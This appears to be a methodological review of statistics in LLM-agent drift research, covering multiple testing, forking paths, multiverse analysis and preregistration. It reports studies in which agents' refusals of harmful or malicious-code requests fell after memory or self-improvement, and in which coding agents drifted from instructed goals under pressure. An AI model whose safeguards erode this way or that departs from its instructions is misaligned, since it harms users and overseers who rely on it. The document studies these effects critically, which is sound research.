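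This follow-up experiment had 320 sessions. Even if all of them tested new agents, split evenly between the two kinds of notes, it had 80% power only for effects of at least about d = 0.31 with the models pooled, or 0.54 within a single model. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, but they base their conclusion that drift persists across sessions on it.

### Drift in 2 to 7% of personas

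Atif and colleagues built about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Each persona had an assigned position on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (security and stability) to self-expression. Personas met in pairs to discuss topics such as retirement ages or automation in shops, and each had about six conversations. After each conversation, a summary went into each persona's memory. The researchers repeated the simulation with three models.

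A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, placed each persona on a five-point scale for each axis, with "balanced" in the middle. Under the strict scheme, a persona matches its assigned value only if the label falls on the assigned side. Under the lenient scheme, "balanced" also counts as a match. A traditional persona that moves from "leaning traditional" to "balanced" has drifted under the strict scheme but not under the lenient one.

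| Model | Strict drift | Lenient drift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The range of 2 to 7% in the paper's abstract comes from the strict scheme. The lenient scheme removes between 58% and 74% of that drift, which suggests that most of it was movement into or out of the middle category. Reporting both schemes was good practice, and under both, drift was rare and Gemma drifted most. But the definitions only cover personas assigned to one end of an axis, so it is unclear how to score a persona assigned to the middle. About a fifth of the personas started in the middle of both axes.

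A more serious problem is that Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its full history, which includes those two. If a persona has six conversations and its position shifts by one point after the second, the average over all six differs from the average over the first two by only two-thirds of a point. Gradual change is even harder to see. If a persona moves steadily by one point between its first and sixth conversations, this comparison shows a shift of 0.4 points, while comparing the first two with the last two would show 0.8.

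The judging method probably hid further drift. The judge read the whole history and, in a single reply, labelled the full history first and then the first two conversations. A language model that has just labelled someone "leaning traditional" is likely to repeat the label. Separate judgements, by a judge that isn't told which conversations came first, would avoid this.

Separate judgements would also be noisier. On a sample of 40 conversations, agreement between the judge and two human annotators was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's repeated labels may match each other better than they match human labels, but nobody measured this. If its labels for the two periods were independent and had a reliability of about 0.41, I would expect far more than 7% of personas to change labels by chance. The low drift rate is therefore weak evidence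 that the values were stable.

The choice of baseline affects the results as much as the scoring does. Only 10.3% of personas were assigned a profile that was both traditional and survival-oriented, but by the end the judge gave that profile to 18.4% of personas with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. Movement away from the assigned profile was common, but most of it was already present in the first two conversations, when fewer than half the personas expressed their assigned values under the strict scheme. This early failure is the study's best-supported finding because it is large and doesn't depend on the overlapping comparison.

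Atif and colleagues ran no significance tests on drift, but they did test whether 15 persona features, such as age, religion and communication style, predicted early failure in each of the three models. They did not correct for running 45 tests. Communication style and the two assigned values predicted early failure in all three models, and these results would almost certainly survive a Bonferroni correction. So would the effect of economic status in Gemini. The effects of gender in Gemma (p = 0.015) and cultural region in GPT-4o (p = 0.041) would not survive either a Bonferroni or a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. If only the ten stronger results are real, the other 35 tests would produce 1.75 false positives on average, so chance could explain the two weak results.

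Atif and colleagues repeated the simulation with 82 personas stripped of demographic details and found slightly more strict drift in every model (3.7%, 4.9% and 8.5%). Those rates are 3, 4 and 7 personas, or 14 cases in total. The original rates would have produced about 10, and the difference could easily be chance.

### A retest with no event in between

Unlike Atif and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measured how much scores move when nothing happens. They created 100 personas that varied in gender, continent and personality. Each persona completed a standard 44-item questionnaire that scores five traits from 1 to 5. It then learned of a life event, such as a promotion or a divorce, wrote a short reflection, and completed the questionnaire again. The 11 events, five traits and 11 models gave 605 combinations to analyse.

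For the retest, personas answered the questionnaire twice in separate conversations, with no event. The average absolute change in their trait scores was still between 0.025 and 0.080 points, depending on the model. After an event and a reflection, it was between 0.100 and 0.237. The increase over the retest was clear in all eight models, but its size varied. Qwen2.5-14B's scores changed about nine times as much after an event as without one, while GPT-5.5's changed only 1.6 times as much (0.100 against 0.064), a difference readers could not see without the retest.

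Only one of those eight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was among the 11 in the main analysis, where Wang and colleagues counted a persona as having moved if a trait score changed by more than 0.1. On four of the five traits, a one-point change in a single answer is enough. The typical share of personas that moved ranged from 42% to 84% across models. The retest results aren't directly comparable because they are average changes, not shares. An average change of 0.080, as in Grok-4.3's retest, could mean that up to about 70% of trait scores changed by one step with no event. The model with the most movement in the main analysis, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, also gave the least consistent answers, and it had no retest.

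Wang and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction separately to each family of tests, but their central claim doesn't depend on it. Research on people documents a direction of change for 27 of the 55 pairs of event and trait, and no definite direction for the other 28. The models' scores moved about equally often in both groups; the typical shares differed by less than five percentage points. When the scores did move, the direction was close to an even split across models, with 14 of the 27 pairs going the same way as people's scores and 13 going the opposite way. For example, every model made retired personas more conscientious, although people tend to become less so. The events seem to shift questionnaire scores in general, so a researcher could have picked almost any trait and event and found apparent personality change.

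The correction matters more for their claim that a persona's gender and continent make little difference. They ran more than 3,000 such tests, and none was significant after correction. But a lack of significant results is weak evidence of no difference. The sizes of the differences are better evidence, since the typical spread between the ten demographic groups was only 0.044 points on the five-point scale.

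### Rises in every model and spikes in small categories

Zhao and colleagues mainly found that agents carried out a larger share of harmful tasks after gaining experience from harmless work. The result is strong because it held in all 21 pairings of seven models and three benchmarks, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

Some of these increases would not be convincing alone. On a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 successes to 23. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the p-value is about 0.29. A paired test would be more sensitive, because the tasks were the same both times, but it requires knowing how many tasks changed in each direction. The consistency across models is more persuasive. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the models were independent, the chance of all seven rising on a given benchmark would be 1 in 128.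 The models share test prompts, so they aren't fully independent, but the control with equally long instructions also supports the result.

The results by category are much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues report that the largest increases in the browser tasks were for fraudulent clicking, fake identities and cyber offences. The 100 browser tasks cover more than ten categories, so the average category has fewer than ten tasks, and one task changes its rate by more than ten percentage points. The three benchmarks and seven models give more than 200 category results, so the largest observed increases would look dramatic even if memory had raised every category's true rate equally. Zhao and colleagues report no significance tests, so there is little basis for saying that memory weakens some kinds of refusal more than others.

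Their explanation for the category results also conflicts with the design. They suggest that agents stored harmful experiences and reused unsafe strategies, but the memories in this experiment came only from harmless tasks.

A longer experiment followed one agent, running on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps. Its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the decline in safety is not random. With 657 test cases, the standard error of this difference is about 2.7 percentage points if the two tests are independent. Later measurements stayed high, but they all came from the same run.

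### Losses too large for a correction to matter

The drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues found in their coding agent was much larger. Of 160 requests for malicious code, the agent refused 159 before it gained experience and 87 afterwards. At least 72 requests went from refused to not refused, and at most one went the other way. The p-value for such an imbalance is below 10⁻²⁰, so the result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

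They saw a similar loss when software redesigned an agent's workflow to improve its coding. Refusals fell from 58 of 160 to 9. The software chose the final workflow based on coding performance, not refusals, so selection probably didn't exaggerate the fall.

All 160 requests in the memory experiment used strategies distilled from one series of coding tasks, so the tiny p-value applies only to that memory. This limit is a bigger source of uncertainty than multiple testing.

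Multiple testing matters more for some of the remedies that Shao and colleagues tried. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals from 87 to 107, and adding a safety instruction to the redesigned workflow raised them from 9 to 21. If the results with and without each remedy are treated as separate samples, both changes have p-values of about 0.02. Shao and colleagues tried remedies for four kinds of self-improvement, and neither change would meet the threshold of 0.0125 that a Bonferroni correction over four tests requires. But telling agents to check outside software for safety raised one model's refusal rate for malicious tools from 7% to 69%, which would remain significant under any reasonable correction.

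### One outcome with a known direction

Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by measuring one thing whose direction they know in advance. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal, exposed them to pressure towards competing goals, and measured how well each agent kept to its original goal. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models showed some drift, but the amount of drift is more informative than its presence, because an agent that starts with perfect adherence can only get worse, and a single lapse counts as drift.

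*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to more realistic software work. Its agents received an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security, and then completed 12 coding tasks. In some runs, comments in the code urged the agent to break the instruction. The outcome of each task was simply whether the code followed the instruction.

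A single outcome can still produce many comparisons. Saebo and colleagues tested three pairs of values in three models. Either value in a pair could be the favoured one, with or without pressure, so each pair had four conditions. Each pair and model gives three comparisons, two between pressure and no pressure and one between the two directions of drift, for a total of 27. With ten runs per condition, a comparison at one time step would need at least eight violations in one condition and none in the other to pass a Bonferroni correction over 27 tests.

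The largest effects meet that standard. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to favour efficiency over security but saw comments in favour of security, it never violated the instruction at the start and violated it in every run by the ninth task. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents consistently drift towards values such as security and privacy. This is broader than their results, because the pattern appeared in five of the nine combinations of model and value pair, and one model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy.

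Saebo and colleagues scored violations mainly with a program that searched the code for fixed patterns, but they also had a language model look for deliberate violations. In runs that favoured convenience without any pressure, the program found increasing violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok, while the language model did not find deliberate ones. The agents may have just failed to follow the instruction. Whether this counts as goal drift depends on which score the researchers treat as the outcome.

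*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to keep models in character while they played students with ADHD. Four models played the students in 1,200 conversations, and four judges rated 18 symptoms at seven checkpoints in each conversation, which produced more than 600,000 ratings. Leins and colleagues combined these into one symptom score per checkpoint, from 0 to 54, and named it as their primary outcome. They also treated the two levels of symptom severity as a replication instead of looking for differences between them.

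Repeating the full persona description reduced drift by 35–38%, and short reminders reduced it by 22–27%. The largest reduction, 87%, came from a condition that Leins and colleagues label exploratory, in which another model wrote specific corrections for the student. That model received the student's current and target scores on all 18 symptoms, which also make up the primary outcome. The corrections may therefore have coached the student on the items used to score it, and a separate measure of the persona would show how much of the improvement extends beyond those items.

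## Forking paths in exploratory agent studies

Saebo and colleagues scored the same coding sessions in two ways, and in some sessions GPT-5 mini seemed to drift on one score but not the other. A team that sees both results can easily find a reason to prefer either score. If the team chooses a score after seeing the results and then runs a single test, its paper will contain one p-value and no sign of multiple testing, but the risk of false drift will be above 5%.

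### How one test can hide many

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish forking paths from "fishing", a deliberate search for significance in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best one. On a forking path, the researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken think the papers they criticize have this second problem, and that researchers often believe it doesn't affect them because they know they didn't go fishing.

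Suppose the drift team has 50 new runs and three other groups of 50 runs, which have completed 50, 100 and 200 tasks. It plots each group's average refusal rate, sees that the largest gap from the new runs is at 100 tasks, and tests only that gap. This choice seems reasonable, since by then the agents have enough memory to matter but haven't yet filled it with repetition. But if memory has no effect, the test will still be significant about 12.5% of the time, because the largest of the three gaps is significant whenever any of them is. The error rate would be the same if the team calculated all three p-values and reported the smallest.

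A test's error rate therefore depends on what the team would have done with other data. If the team would have tested the gap at 100 tasks whatever the plot showed, for example because the memory store holds exactly 100 entries, the false positive rate stays at 5%. Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran, but they argue that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted reasoning about hypothetical data.

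A theory stated in advance doesn't prevent this, because one theory can usually predict many different statistical results. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on maths problems about health care and Republicans on problems about the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. Similarly, a team studying drift that expects memory to make agents "less careful" could find support in fewer refusals, more partial answers to harmful requests, or lower scores on a value such as security.

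Gelman and Loken also discuss Daryl Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception. One experiment tested the hypothesis that people can sense the future position of erotic images. Bem and his co-authors defended its result by saying that the hypothesis was specific, directional and based on earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this account of their motives but reply that significantly worse performance would also have fitted the theory, since arousal might interfere with precognition.

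Another of their examples involves a questionnaire, as most drift studies do. A study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistribution found no significant interaction with social class in its American sample when it used the full attitude scale. After the researchers dropped two items that correlated poorly with the rest, the interaction became significant. Dropping unreliable items can be good practice, but these researchers might have kept them if the full scale had produced a significant interaction. The same problem arises when a drift team removes two inconsistent questions from a value scale after seeing the results.

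Forking paths matter most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. Shao and colleagues found a steep fall in their coding agent's refusals that no plausible choice of baseline or scoring would explain. A shift of a few percentage points could much more easily result from such choices.

### Choices open to a drift researcher

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices that researchers can make in experiments with AI agents, including whether an agent keeps its memory between trials. A specification is one complete set of these choices. Eight of the choices matter especially for value drift.

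| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Baseline window | before the first task; after five tasks; the average of the two |
| End point | after 50, 100 or 200 tasks |
| Memory system | retrieved notes; a running summary; the full history |
| Prompt wording | the original questionnaire; a paraphrase |
| Grading model | either of two language models |
| Form of the change | signed; absolute |
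| Refusals to answer a question | leave out; score as the midpoint; ask again |
| Models reported | all; only those that answered enough questions |

Atif and colleagues' comparison of the first two conversations with the full history showed how a baseline can hide gradual change. An early end point can also hide it. Seckin and colleagues would have missed the effect in their radicalization study if the conversation had lasted only a few turns.

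Researchers can reduce the freedom to choose a memory system by testing several. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found drift with every method of delivering memories that it tried. If it had found drift with only one method, a paper reporting only that method would have looked just as convincing.

Prompt wording affects some measures much more than others. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, five language models each rewrote the prompts. Scores on a standard value questionnaire varied across the rewrites by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. For a value with an average score of 4, 9.3% is about 0.37 points, as large as many shifts a drift study might report.

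The choice of grading model can affect results even when every candidate grader is accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 grading designs and found that they were 96.5% accurate on average. But on ambiguous items, two designs that differed only in the grading model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Drift studies contain many ambiguous items, such as replies that decline a harmful request but still give some useful details. A team can't always correct for a change of grader afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new grader can rank items in a different order, which no single conversion from new scores to old ones can undo.

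The choice between signed and absolute values can reverse a result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents analyse the same stock market data. Some agents measured market efficiency by the correlation between successive returns. Those that used its absolute value found a typical trend of +1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found −0.6%. In a drift study, absolute changes also have the upward bias described earlier, so using them can by itself make a stable agent appear to have changed.

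Refusals to answer can be even harder to handle. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how strongly an assistant's answers followed the political identity of its user. DeepSeek's slope on abortion was 1.53 when the researchers left refusals out and 0.36 when they scored them as the midpoint. The same change raised Gemma's slope on climate from 0.20 to 0.69, because Gemma mostly refused to answer sceptical users. Both methods are defensible, since a refusal is a missing answer but may also seem neutral to the user.

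These choices also affect one another. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which put Swiss political questions to language models, Gemini refused 98% of referendum questions in a short German prompt but only 13% when the prompt gave the full context. On another questionnaire, the researchers excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. Prompt wording can therefore determine how many refusals a team must handle and which models remain in its results.

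### What a correction over 60 tests leaves out

A team might hold the memory system, prompt and models fixed and still have three baselines, three end points, two graders, two forms of change and three ways to treat refusals. That gives

3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108

specifications for each dimension, or 6,480 for the battery of 60. With two memory systems, two prompts and the freedom to report any combination of three models, the number rises to 3,024 per dimension and more than 180,000 in all.

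The Bonferroni correction for 60 tests assumes that the team would have calculated the same 60 p-values whatever the data showed. If the team instead chose the most favourable of 108 specifications for each dimension, each p-value would be the smallest of 108 possible values. The correction cannot account for this, because the other 107 p-values for each dimension are not in the paper and the team may never have calculated them.

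The 108 specifications reuse much of the same data, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 108 independent tests. If they were equivalent to ten, the chance of at least one false positive after the correction would be about 39% instead of 5%, and if they were equivalent to three, it would be about 14%. These figures assume that the team always ends up with the most favourable specification. A team that is only occasionally influenced by what it sees would have a lower error rate, but neither the team nor its readers could calculate it.

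Researchers can correct for the forks they can list. They could extend the permutation test described earlier from 60 tests to all 6,480 analyses. This would account for the overlap between specifications, whereas dividing 0.05 by 6,480 would be far too strict. But it wouldn't cover a fork nobody thought to list, and it needs data for every option, including replies to both prompts if the prompt wording was one of the forks.

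### An anchoring experiment run 2,430 ways

Vaccaro used a simple experiment on anchoring to show how much such choices can matter. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Vaccaro tested for it in nine language models, using three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways to present the anchor, and five questions, and analysed the results with and without outliers. This gave 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

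For each one, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

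A report that seems especially careful because it covers several models might be the most misleading kind. A researcher who tests nine models has 84 ways to choose three to report, and could pick three that agree and present them as evidence that the effect generalizes. Results from several models are good evidence only if readers know how many models the researcher tried.

The range of scores exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some of the variation comes from real differences between models and between questions, which a good study of anchoring would measure. With so many specifications, sampling noise will also produce some extreme scores. Vaccaro calls the experiment illustrative and doesn't claim to have settled whether language models show anchoring.

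Testing another specification in an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist would need to recruit more people. Vaccaro argues that researchers should therefore preregister these experiments. Because reruns are fast and cheap, forking paths in agent studies include choices about how to produce the data as well as how to analyse them. If a team studying drift dislikes its questionnaire, the team can rewrite it and run the agents again the same afternoon.

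### AI analysts with opposed beliefs

People rarely record the analyses they consider and reject, but researchers can log everything an AI analyst does. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI analysts four scientific questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, 20 analysts had a prompt stating one belief and 20 had a prompt stating an opposing one. All 40 received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each analyst fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 for its final report.

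On immigration, the two groups of analysts estimated how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Their average estimates differed by 2 percentage points. Human research teams with opposed views had differed by 2.8 points on the same survey data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare support. The analysts' estimates still differed by 0.8 points in the direction of their beliefs, so at least some of the gap came from their choices rather than the data.

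In the logs, the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. Later, two analysts with opposed beliefs found almost the same negative relationship between immigration and welfare support in a simple model. The anti-immigration analyst treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the pro-immigration analyst blamed differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Both responses are reasonable, but an analyst who looks for problems only in unwelcome results will tend to end up with the results they prefer. The gap between the groups' results grew over the ten rounds, and again when the analysts chose which model to report.

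An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%). Three people with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The human figure is uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed. All of them worked from summaries of the final analysis, so they could check whether it was sound but not how the analyst had arrived at it. Readers of a drift paper usually can't check that either.

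Nobody told these analysts to search for a preferred result, but they fit 100 models and reported one, which is closer to fishing than to running a single test. Gao and Xiao's analysts had no assigned beliefs and still disagreed widely, mainly because they chose different measures. Written reviews from other AI agents led 42% of them to change their measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. The spread shrank only after the analysts saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they copied those reports.

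Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a smaller effect of belief. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets and told every analyst which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor read the full transcripts and passed 3,303 of the analyses. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect on how often analysts supported it, while telling them to look for supporting evidence had a large effect. Support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under instructions that openly encouraged p-hacking (searching for a significant result) than under the most sceptical instructions. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses done under the p-hacking instructions and 23% of those done under neutral ones. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in support but did not close it.

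The number of rounds may explain why belief alone had a larger effect in Miao and colleagues' experiment. Their analysts had to work through ten rounds while seeing the earlier results, and the effect was near zero in the first round. The larger effect probably doesn't come from letting the analysts choose what to estimate, because they found a similar effect when that was fixed too. For drift studies, this suggests that a team's expectations do more damage the longer it keeps revising an analysis while seeing the results.

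### Specification curves and multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the specifications they consider reasonable and report all the results. They often display these in a specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest with their confidence intervals. A grid underneath marks the choices behind each estimate. If all the highest estimates in a drift study used the same grading model, readers would see that in the grid.

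Gao and Xiao summarize such results with three numbers. The sign-consistency rate is the share of specifications that agree with the published direction. The survival rate is the share that also reach significance. The third number is the gap between the survival rates of a choice's options, which measures how much that choice matters. In one published study, the conclusion survived in 58% of specifications with the original definition of the outcome and in 2% with an alternative, a gap of 56 percentage points, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the outcome is defined.

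AI agents listed, checked and ran 1,755 specifications across ten published studies, mostly in information systems and finance. The direction of an effect was usually more robust than its statistical significance. In one study, 95% of specifications agreed with the published direction, but only 3% were also significant. That study's researchers had calculated their standard errors as if observations within the same treated group were more independent than they were. A team studying drift makes the same mistake when it counts each reply, rather than each agent run, as an independent observation.

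A low survival rate doesn't always mean an effect is absent. In another of the ten studies, all 216 estimates had the published sign, but only 30% were individually significant. Gao and Xiao also tested the curve as a whole by comparing it with curves from shuffled data, and got a p-value of 0.035. Many specifications may each have too little power to detect a small effect, even when such consistent estimates would be unlikely by chance.

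### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported analysis is among those the researchers could have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how the result would vary with new data. The m-value, short for multiverse value, keeps the data fixed and asks how the result would vary with the analysis. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a set of reasonable ones, then

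m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

Suppose a drift team reports a z-score of 3.1 for malware refusals, and only two of the 108 specifications, including the reported one, give a score that high. The m-value is 2 × 2/108, or about 0.037. The reported result is therefore among the most extreme the data could have given, and readers should ask why the team chose that specification.

To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications from their AI analysts, including some from analysts with no assigned belief, and compared them with 897 specifications from 42 human teams. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, whereas about 5% would have if they had been typical of the set. The share was 40% among significant human results and 16.7% among significant results from the AI analysts.

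Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. People and AI analysts may also prefer different methods, which would make some human results look extreme even if nobody had selected them. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of model that the AI analysts never tried. Rebuilding the reference set with a different company's AI model gave similar m-values, but this doesn't rule out tendencies that AI models share.

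An m-value also doesn't show whether drift is real. If one specification uses a much more precise measure than the rest, it may correctly detect drift and still have a small m-value. And if all 108 specifications treat replies as independent when they come from a few runs, a false result can look typical.

### Which specifications count as reasonable

The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which specifications the researchers include. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes a dispute over how teenagers' use of digital technology relates to their well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that any link was small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same datasets, and concluded that social media use had a substantial negative link with well-being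 among girls.

The two curves partly answered different questions, since one covered digital technology in general and the other social media. Rohrer and colleagues warn that mixing questions in one multiverse makes the results look more uncertain than they are. Whether agents move in a common direction (signed change) is also a different question from whether they move at all (absolute change). Each memory system is arguably a separate treatment, and each model a separate subject. A team studying drift should therefore give these separate curves, and vary within a curve only choices that don't change the question, such as which of two equally good graders to use.

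The share of specifications that show drift is not the probability that drift occurred. Suppose a team has three ways to score partial answers and only one produces drift, so a third of the specifications show it. If the team adds two minor variants of that method and they also show drift, the share rises to three-fifths, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent. Hall and colleagues, in a survey that Rohrer and colleagues cite, call this mistake the "illusion of probability".

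AI analysts can produce long lists of specifications, but they also miss methods that human analysts use. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's analysts fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions. The wording of the task may have encouraged this. The choice of measure also varied with the underlying model. For market efficiency, 87% of the analysts running on Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, and every analyst running on Claude Opus used another.

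Lists of analytic choices written by people can be incomplete too. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) re-examined 204 of Bertran and colleagues' analyses and 19 by human teams. The original list of choices did not cover a third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from the AI analyses. Balaji and colleagues also compared code with written reports and found that 7% to 9% of decisions appeared only in the code. A reader who builds a multiverse from a paper's methods section will miss those decisions.

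An independent reviewer can remove bad options, but many will remain debatable. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent proposes options and another decides whether each is justified in theory, statistically valid and different from the others. Of 1,857 options for the ten studies, the second agent rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. When a third of the options are questionable, a team that lists its options after seeing the results can choose the ones that agree with its conclusion.

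*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, shows a manageable way to report analysis choices. It names one primary specification, which excludes refusals and a duplicate question, and compares its results across 48 specifications. This approach would protect a drift study against forking paths only if the team chose the primary specification and the alternatives before seeing any scores.

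## What preregistration fixes and where it fails

Preregistration lets a team show that it chose its specification before seeing any scores. The team writes down its hypotheses, outcomes and analyses and deposits the document with a registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. The registry dates and freezes the text, so readers can compare the plan with the paper.

For the hypothetical drift study, a complete plan reduces 6,480 possible analyses to the 60 that the team intends to run, so a correction for 60 tests works as intended. But if the plan fixes everything except how to treat refusals to answer, the team still has three options for each dimension, and the chance of a false positive after a Bonferroni correction could be as high as 14%.

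In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz describes a simulation by Simmons and colleagues of five choices that psychologists commonly leave open, such as which of two outcomes to analyse and whether to collect more data. Leaving all five open together raised the false positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

Preregistration doesn't fix a bad plan. If a team registers 60 uncorrected tests, an analysis that counts replies instead of runs, or a design with no control for prompt length, the results will be as misleading as they would have been without registration.

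### From a bare registration to a registered report

Researchers use the word "preregistered" for studies with very different levels of commitment. A bare registration records that a study exists and roughly what it is about. According to Maziarz, ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, at first required very few details of a trial's design and nothing about its primary outcome or analysis. Such a record helps others notice when a study is never published, but researchers can still make nearly all their analysis choices after seeing the data.

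A detailed analysis plan, which economists call a preanalysis plan, closes most of these gaps. In a drift study, it would specify the baseline, the grader, the exclusions, the statistical test and the family of tests covered by the multiple-comparisons correction, in enough detail that two people following it separately would get the same p-values.

In a registered report, researchers send their plan to a journal, which reviews it and provisionally accepts the paper before they collect any data. The journal then publishes the paper whether or not the agent drifts, so the researchers have much less reason to look for a favourable analysis. Reviewers can also point out a missing control group while there is still time to add one.

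### What happened when researchers began to register

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

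That division is also the study's main weakness, because the effect of registration can't be separated from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. For example, trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs weren't being compared with stronger treatments. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. They say they can't show that registration caused the decline.

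Registration may have mattered by preventing researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to switch, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a success, almost exactly the share before 2000. A team measuring drift on 60 dimensions would have even more outcomes to choose from.

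In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard psychology articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard articles.

The 96% figure is hard to believe even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in those articles were true, the studies would still have needed an average power of about 96% to confirm so many. So some kind of selection must have shaped the standard literature. The comparison can't separate the part of the gap caused by journals rejecting negative results from the part caused by flexible analysis, since registered reports limit both. It is also observational, because researchers choose the format themselves, and they may choose it more often for hypotheses they doubt.

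The most useful evidence for drift research comes from economics, because it separates the effect of registering a study from the effect of planning its analysis. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, gathered 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading journals. When researchers search for significance, their results tend to pile up just past the threshold. They found no meaningful difference in the distribution of results between registered and unregistered studies published from 2018 to 2021, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

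These studies appeared in the same journals over the same few years, so changes over time are much less of a problem than in the heart trials. But economists weren't randomly assigned to write plans, and those who write complete ones may be more careful in other ways. The result still fits the forking-paths explanation, because a registration that leaves the outcome or the exclusions open lets researchers choose them later. Brodeur and colleagues note that registrations often aren't detailed enough to constrain researchers.

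### Plans that researchers did not follow

A plan also has no effect if researchers depart from it and readers don't check. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the first articles to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, published between 2015 and 2017. The journal did not review the plans. Claesen and colleagues set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't tell with confidence which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

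Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that the researchers had not fully disclosed. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies), which are two of the easiest ways to produce a significant result. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt where a plan was ambiguous, so the true count may be higher.

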